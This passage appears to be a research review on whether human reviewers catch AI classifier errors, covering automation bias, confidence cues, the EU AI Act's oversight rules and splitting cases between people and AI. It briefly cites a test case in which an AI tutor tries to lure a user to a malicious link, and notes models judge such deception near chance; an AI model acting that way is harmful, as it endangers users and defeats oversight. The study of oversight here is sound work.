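*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people use advice better when they can see the calculation behind it. For each of 120 missions, 193 participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on speed, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A program recommended one, but it sometimes left out a hazard, such as a thunderstorm, or miscalculated its effect. Everyone saw the program's final scores. Half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much each had changed the score.

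The extra detail made no significant difference to how many errors people caught. With a program that was 90% reliable, participants rejected 65% of the wrong recommendations when they had the detail and 67% when they did not. Participants with the detail did have a higher "hit rate", 94% compared with 88%, but a hit meant accepting right advice and also correctly judging whether the information behind it was accurate, so this rate doesn't measure how many errors people caught.

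The detail did make people faster, as their correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 18.0 for those without it. Participants may have used the easier check mainly to save time, which would be sensible with a program that is usually right. Those given the extra detail rejected 65% of the wrong recommendations from the 90% reliable program, compared with 76% from a program that was 65% reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked at the calculation less when the program seemed dependable. They did not track participants' eyes, so some people may have looked at the calculation but not understood it.

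The form of the errors may also have mattered. A maze route that crosses a wall is visibly wrong, but a hazard that the program ignored appeared only as a missing symbol on a chart. The letter-search experiments showed that reviewers are poor at noticing what a system has left unmarked, and they may also miss gaps in its explanations.

### Confidence displays

Showing reviewers the classifier's confidence can raise their sensitivity, but only if confidence tends to be lower for wrong labels than for right ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was true of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, which answered each question 20 times and reported its confidence. On a mixed set of 191 questions, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. When the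 model judged whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

The 81% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.24. If the confidence score and the reviewer's own impression are unrelated, and the reviewer weighs them perfectly, then

combined d′ = √(reviewer's d′² + confidence score's d′²).

The d′ of the experts who reviewed EduPanel would rise from about 1.13 to about 1.67. At the same wrongful flag rate of 10%, their catch rate would rise from 44% to about 65%. This is close to the best case, because items that confuse a model often confuse people too. The 81% also comes from very different kinds of questions, and confidence may separate right from wrong answers less well within a single job.

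A confidence score that distinguishes correct labels from wrong ones no better than chance has a d′ of zero and doesn't help a reviewer find errors. Rescaling the scores so that labels marked "80%" are right 80% of the time doesn't fix this. Every label could be marked 80%, and the reviewer still couldn't tell which ones to check. On one set of deception cases, GPT-5-mini was right only 59% of the time while its confidence stayed high. Displaying that confidence could well discourage a reviewer from flagging an error.

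Some evidence suggests that people can use accurate confidence cues. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) in which the wording of a language model's explanations matched its internal confidence. People became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which means they became more sensitive to errors and not just more cautious.

### Descriptions of known failures

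A reviewer who knows where a classifier fails most often can check those labels more strictly and accept more of the others. Suppose the insurance company discovers that 60 of the 100 wrong labels are on the 200 handwritten letters. This means 30% of the handwritten letters are mislabeled, compared with only 5% of the typed ones.

The employee from the first example caught 60 errors and wrongly flagged 90 correct labels. If the employee used a separate threshold for each kind of letter, with the same d′ and the same view of how harmful each mistake is, they would catch about 69 errors and wrongly flag about 77 correct labels. The description improves both figures without making the employee better at reading letters. A general warning would have lowered the threshold for every letter, so the employee would have caught more errors but also wrongly flagged more correct labels.

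Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested descriptions of this kind in three domains in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). According to Blanchard and colleagues, people who read where the AI tended to fail detected more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately. This is among the best results for any aid, and it fits the earlier finding that operators detected more failures when they knew which conditions made automation unreliable.

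Before reviewers can be given a description of a classifier's error pattern, someone must find the pattern, which takes a set of inputs whose correct labels are known. Reviewers must also be able to recognise the pattern in the input. They can recognise "handwritten letters", but not "letters unlike the training data" unless the screen points out which letters are unusual. A description also becomes misleading when the company retrains the classifier and it starts making different errors.

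### Judging before seeing the label

Some procedures try to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several of these "cognitive forcing functions" on decisions about food. One example is making the person wait before the AI's help appears. Asking for the person's own judgement first works on the same principle. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the procedures reduced overreliance on wrong advice but also made people follow right advice less. Participants also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so user satisfaction would be a poor way to choose among them.

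Judging first made little difference in the earlier experiments with mammograms and noisy photographs.

Asking reviewers to label an item before they see the classifier's label also gives the organisation an independent answer to compare with it. The organisation can send every disagreement to a second person, even if the first reviewer later changes their answer to match the classifier's. But someone must then label every item from scratch, which removes much of the reason for using a classifier. An organisation could reduce this work by asking for independent answers only on a random sample, or on the kinds of input where the classifier is known to be weak.

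### Two suggested answers, or several smaller questions

Xu and colleagues tried two other ways to help people with questions on which the model had low confidence. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, the model split the question into parts, answered those on which it had high confidence, passed the rest to a person, and combined the results into a final answer. The 122 test questions ranged from reading comprehension to deception by AI assistants, and the participants were not specialists.

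| Help from the model | Accuracy when the model was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when the model was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing people two suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 points when the model was right, but the 5-point gain when it was wrong was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overreliance. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

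The two gains differ by 12 points, but the paper's confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so chance could account for the difference. People were no less accurate with wrong suggestions than with none. The suggestions failed to help them correct the model, but there is no clear sign that they did harm on average.

Splitting questions into parts produced neither the same asymmetry nor a significant gain. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of asymmetry to people answering the parts without seeing the model's answers. However, they also describe the screen as showing the model's proposed answer to each part, so this explanation is doubtful.

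The results also varied greatly by task. The procedure helped with questions that required several separate facts, where a person could look up whichever one the model was missing. It failed on every question about deception. In one deception case, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the case into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, with none about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. A reviewer who sees only the parts a model selects will miss any error in how it divided the task.

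### Planted wrong labels

An organisation can add labels it knows to be wrong to a reviewer's work and then reveal which ones the reviewer missed. These planted errors make wrong labels seem more common, which should make reviewers readier to flag labels, much as feedback with a higher proportion of targets did in the blood cell experiment. If the feedback explains each miss, it might also raise reviewers' sensitivity by teaching them to recognise errors they would otherwise overlook.

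None of the experiments described here compares label reviewers who receive planted errors with reviewers who do not, so the size of either effect is unclear. Gegoff and colleagues gave every participant feedback after every mission, so their results cannot show what the feedback contributed. Participants still accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations from the more reliable program.

Planted errors are more certain to be useful for measuring the catch rate, which an organisation otherwise cannot know. If a reviewer's true catch rate is 60%, 20 planted errors give an estimate with a margin of about 21 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes about 92. The planted errors must also resemble the classifier's real mistakes, since a reviewer who catches every obvious planted error may still miss most of the claims filed under the wrong policy. The organisation also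 needs a sample of labels it knows are correct, to check whether feedback also makes reviewers flag more correct labels as wrong.

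## The argument for human review as a safeguard

Organisations and lawmakers often rely on a human reviewer to protect people from a classifier's mistakes. Their reasoning needs four premises:

1. When a label is wrong, the reviewer has evidence that shows it.
2. The reviewer looks at that evidence.
3. The reviewer's flags do more good than harm.
4. The reviewer has the authority, time and will to act.

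If all four are true, review removes errors. They can be true for one kind of error and false for another, so the argument may hold for misfiled birthday cards but not for claims filed under the wrong policy.

### Testing the premises

Reviewers often lack the evidence they need to catch an error, or the knowledge to use it. Beck and colleagues' participants caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about valid figures, even though the screen showed a summary of the rules. Hiring reviewers who know emissions accounting would probably help with these errors, but no reviewer can catch an error when the input doesn't contain the answer.

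Reviewers also don't always look at what they are reviewing. In the letter searches, people who accepted a false detection had probably never looked inside the box. The best reply to this objection is that people look more when checking is easy or pays better, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with mazes. But when errors are rare, even an easy check seldom finds anything.

Human review can also add more errors than it removes. A reviewer with the EduPanel experts' catch rate and wrongful flag rate would do this once the classifier was more than about 81% accurate. Defenders of review can fairly object that this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that the organisation overturns every flagged label. But an organisation that relies on the first objection has to know how harmful each mistake is, and one that relies on the second has to check flagged labels again.

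Finally, reviewers may see an error and correct only part of it. Greek teachers who could see the marked answers removed only about half of the error in a grade that was too harsh. Defenders of human review can reply that those teachers had little at stake, and that an employer can give its reviewers time, authority and a reason to care. But an employer can also take these away. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 55 seconds on a table, and at that pace 800 letters would take more than 12 hours. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

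### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what human oversight of high-risk systems must involve. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

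- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The list covers evidence, attention and authority, but not whether the overseers' interventions do more good than harm. Article 14 requires effective oversight, but it does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or require anyone to compare errors before and after review.

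The clause on automation bias is weak if a provider responds to it with just a warning, because the strong warning in Peters and Scharlau's study barely changed how people handled right and wrong advice. A provider could do more by telling overseers which kinds of input the system handles badly. The duty to explain the system's limitations arguably already requires this.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of names. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would reject 60% of false matches and 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would stop 84% of the false matches and 19% of the true ones. They would stop fewer false matches if the same resemblance fooled both. The requirement does not cover law enforcement, migration,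 border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists;
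- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

A system already on the market or in use before the date the rules apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The same regulation also softened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding.

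### Automation bias and lost skill

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research for policymakers, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. It concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Its main example is Beck and colleagues' finding that people corrected fewer incorrect figures when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. It does not mention that people also rejected fewer correct figures when extra effort was required.

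The report also describes a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support began. This is a problem for the argument for human review, since a reviewer who is skilled enough to catch errors today may be less skilled after a year of working with the classifier. A short experiment would not reveal such a decline. According to the report, research on these effects is at an early stage.

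Some of the remedies it lists, such as making people more accountable for their decisions, come from research on older kinds of automation. For AI, it mentions periodic tests of employees and "reliance drills", which check whether staff depend on a system too much. Planted wrong labels could serve this purpose. The report adds that how useful such measures are depends heavily on context. Making people work without AI also has a drawback, since they often use it for convenience.

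### Whether the rules legitimise bad systems

Human review might reduce a classifier's errors and still leave people worse off, if the organisation would not have used the classifier without the promise of review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) makes this objection to rules that require human review.

Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, including 23 passed or proposed laws. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in certain cases but requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions.

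According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what these rules expect. The rules therefore give false reassurance. They let agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for any harm onto the employee who was supposed to check.

Suppose an agency's caseworkers make 80 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. The agency replaces them with a classifier that makes 150, and a reviewer corrects 60 of these but changes 20 correct decisions to wrong ones. That leaves 110 mistakes, which is 40 fewer than the classifier would make alone but 30 more than the caseworkers made. Suppose also that a rule allowed the agency to use the classifier only with human review. The rule added 30 mistakes if the agency would otherwise have kept its caseworkers, but prevented 40 if it would have used the classifier without review. Green's objection therefore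 depends on what agencies would do without such rules, and this may differ from one agency to another.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad if it covers every kind of error, since Papenmeier and colleagues' participants caught about 99% of the wrong labels on easy sentences. But Green's proposed reform does not depend on the claim being true everywhere, because an agency whose reviewers do catch errors could meet its requirements. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not use the algorithm until the explanation was approved.

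*Keeping an Eye on AI* (the 2026 framework) accepts much of this criticism. It warns that oversight can become symbolic, and that overseers who are held responsible but lack the power to prevent harm can become scapegoats. It proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and dividing the work among three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, a system designer might look for a decline in the model's performance over many reports, and a compliance officer might order retraining.

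Flags from a mediocre reviewer can be useful when people look at many of them together. Suppose a reviewer who catches 44% of wrong labels and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones checks 1,000 labels a week. If the classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 15%, the number of flags should rise from about 117 to 151, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce. An engineer could notice the problem and withdraw the model, even though most of the flags were unjustified. This works only if the reviewer's habits stay the same.

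The framework also lists conditions for successful oversight. Overseers need the relevant information, must notice it and interpret it correctly, and must be both able and permitted to intervene in time. It distinguishes three increasingly demanding goals:

- taking over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence;
- detecting inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them;
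- relying on the AI so well that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

An organisation that claims to have "human oversight" should say whether it means that staff can take over during a breakdown or that they can catch a plausible wrong label, because evidence of the first ability does not show the second.

The framework includes a template for documenting all this, which has been tried out on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. These trials show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but not that overseers catch more errors when an organisation uses it. The framework therefore answers Green with a better design for oversight, but not yet with evidence of better results.

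### Where review works

Human review is easiest to defend when the errors are obvious to anyone. A reviewer who catches 99% of wrong labels and wrongly flags 1% of right ones reduces the total number of errors as long as the classifier is less than 99% accurate. But few organisations can assume that all their errors are obvious, and a company that already uses software to reject impossible labels may have only subtle errors left.

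Reviewers can also contribute information that the model lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. An insurance employee might know that a customer phoned yesterday to withdraw a complaint. This contribution can remain useful even as models get better at reading letters, unless the company starts giving the model the same information.

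Reviewers are also useful for appeals, because wrong decisions are more common among appealed cases than among all cases. Suppose a benefits agency's classifier is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and that 40% of the people it gets wrong appeal, as do 2% of the others. The agency receives 20 appeals against wrong decisions and 19 against right ones. A reviewer with a 44% catch rate and a 10% wrongful flag rate would correct about nine wrong decisions and overturn about two right ones, whereas checking every case would add more errors than it removed. People who appeal can also bring new evidence, which should raise the catch rate.

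Appeals still miss many errors. In this example, 30 of the 50 people with wrong decisions never appeal, and someone who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to. Green notes that people often receive no notice of an automated decision and have no real chance to inspect or challenge it. An agency that relies on appeals has to tell people that a classifier was involved and what information it used.

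Some reasons for involving a person do not depend on how many wrong labels that person catches. A person refused a benefit may be entitled to an explanation from an official who can consider circumstances that the categories do not cover. Green criticises oversight rules but accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. This reason holds even if officials catch few wrong labels, but in that case the agency shouldn't present them as a safeguard against the classifier's errors. The agency should remain answerable for the classifier it chose.

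### Dividing the cases

An organisation can also let the AI decide some cases alone and give people the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to choose which cases go where, and tested it on fact-checking. The method, for tasks with two categories such as true and false, has five steps:

1. Adjust the AI's predictions, using cases with known answers, so that 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true really are true.
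2. Show people the predictions and measure how often they classify statements correctly at each level. This share is V(x), where x is the probability the AI gives that a statement is true.
3. Compare V(x) with the accuracy of simply following the AI, which is the larger of x and 1 − x.
4. Automate the cases where following the AI is more accurate, and give people the others.
5. Use V to decide how much of the prediction people should see, then test the whole plan on new people.

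The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI words that probability or which other cases the AI handles alone. If this assumption holds, the researchers can predict how a plan will perform before anyone tries it.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could search the web. When the AI gave a 50% probability that a statement was true, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for following the AI. But when the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had copied it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%.

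V also showed that people should see the full prediction. They were right on an estimated 73% of statements when the AI's figure was 24%, and on 79% when it was 81%. If the AI merged these two groups in a mix that averaged 57%, and showed that average for every statement, people's predicted accuracy would be 64%, compared with about 76% with the separate figures.

In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried five plans. The times below are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.

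| Plan | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident, people see its prediction on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people work alone on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the AI's prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with one of three broad predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
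| People decide everything without the AI's prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The AI alone would have been right on 73.3% of the statements. Having people decide every case with the AI's prediction, which is the plan closest to ordinary label review, was slightly less accurate, at 72.3%. Dividing the cases between people and the AI raised accuracy to 74.9% and took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. Showing people the prediction on their share of the cases added almost nothing. But where a law or policy requires a person to decide every case, the prediction is worth showing, because accuracy without it was 68.9%.

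Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated definitely false, 29% were true. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment instead gave too little weight to the AI. An organisation should therefore measure V with its own staff rather than use a value from another study.

The method assigns each case to the best available decision-maker, but even that one may not be accurate enough. If the AI rates a statement as 69% likely to be true, the method lets the AI decide, although about 31% of such labels will be wrong. Sending these cases to people would not help on average. If a wrong label could do serious harm, the organisation needs better evidence or a way to leave the case undecided, as it does when the inputs are poor.

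People have less to add as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, is 86.4% accurate when working alone with web search. Accuracy would rise to 86.7% if people decided the 13.9% of statements on which they are expected to do better than the model. If people decided every statement while seeing the model's predictions, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the newer model's predictions as they did to GPT-4o's.

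### When reviewed labels become data

Organisations often use reviewed labels to measure a classifier's accuracy and train its successor. If a reviewer accepts a wrong label, it enters the records as a correct answer, and the classifier appears to have been right. Even if a specialist settles every flag correctly,

measured accuracy = true accuracy + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − catch rate).

In the earlier example of a thousand letters, 100 labels are wrong and the reviewer catches 60 of them. The classifier is right on 90% of the letters but scores 94% against the reviewed labels, because the 40 missed errors count as correct. If the reviewer had accepted every label, the classifier would have scored 100%.

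These records can also make a better classifier look worse. Suppose a new one gets all 40 of those letters right, along with 910 of the other 960. Its true accuracy is 95%, but it scores 91% because its correct labels on those 40 letters don't match the wrong ones in the records and so count as errors. The company would probably keep the old classifier.

A classifier trained on reviewed labels can learn the errors that reviewers missed. Reviewers miss some kinds of error more often than others. If they miss nearly all the claims filed under the wrong policy, the next classifier will learn to file them that way, and reviewers who missed the error before will probably accept it again. Each round of review would then seem to confirm that the classifier is right.

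Even careful human labels contain mistakes, and these mistakes matter more as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 statements from their fact-checking database. They disagreed with the official label on three and found too little information to judge another three. They also examined 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official label, and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share held for all its disagreements, the model would contradict a clearly correct label in only about 5% of its answers, instead of the 13.6% that its score implies. However, checking only disagreements misses mistakes that the model and the label share.

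To find shared mistakes, an organisation needs labels from people who have not seen the classifier's answer. It should use these labels for evaluation, not training. It should also record how it got each of its other labels, so that engineers can tell labels that someone merely accepted from labels that a specialist worked out independently.

### What to measure before claiming a human check

Before an organisation tells customers or regulators that human review makes its classifier safer, it should measure:

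- how often the classifier is wrong, using a random sample that people label without seeing its answers;
- the catch rate and wrongful flag rate for each important kind of error, with planted wrong labels to supplement the rare ones;
- how many labels review corrects and how many it spoils, and how much harm each kind of mistake does;
- how long reviewers spend on each label, and how often a justified flag leads to the right correction;
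- how the final error rate compares with that of the classifier alone and of the process it replaced.

Finding out whether review corrects more labels than it spoils takes fairly little work, because only the labels that reviewers changed can affect the result. An expert can judge these without knowing which label came from the classifier. If a reviewer changed 117 of 1,000 labels, the expert would not need to look at the other 883.

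Measuring the catch rate takes more work, because the missed errors are among the labels that reviewers accepted. If 5% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 errors, too few for a precise estimate. The organisation should repeat the measurements whenever it retrains the classifier or the inputs change. It should also occasionally have reviewers label items unaided to see whether they are losing skill.
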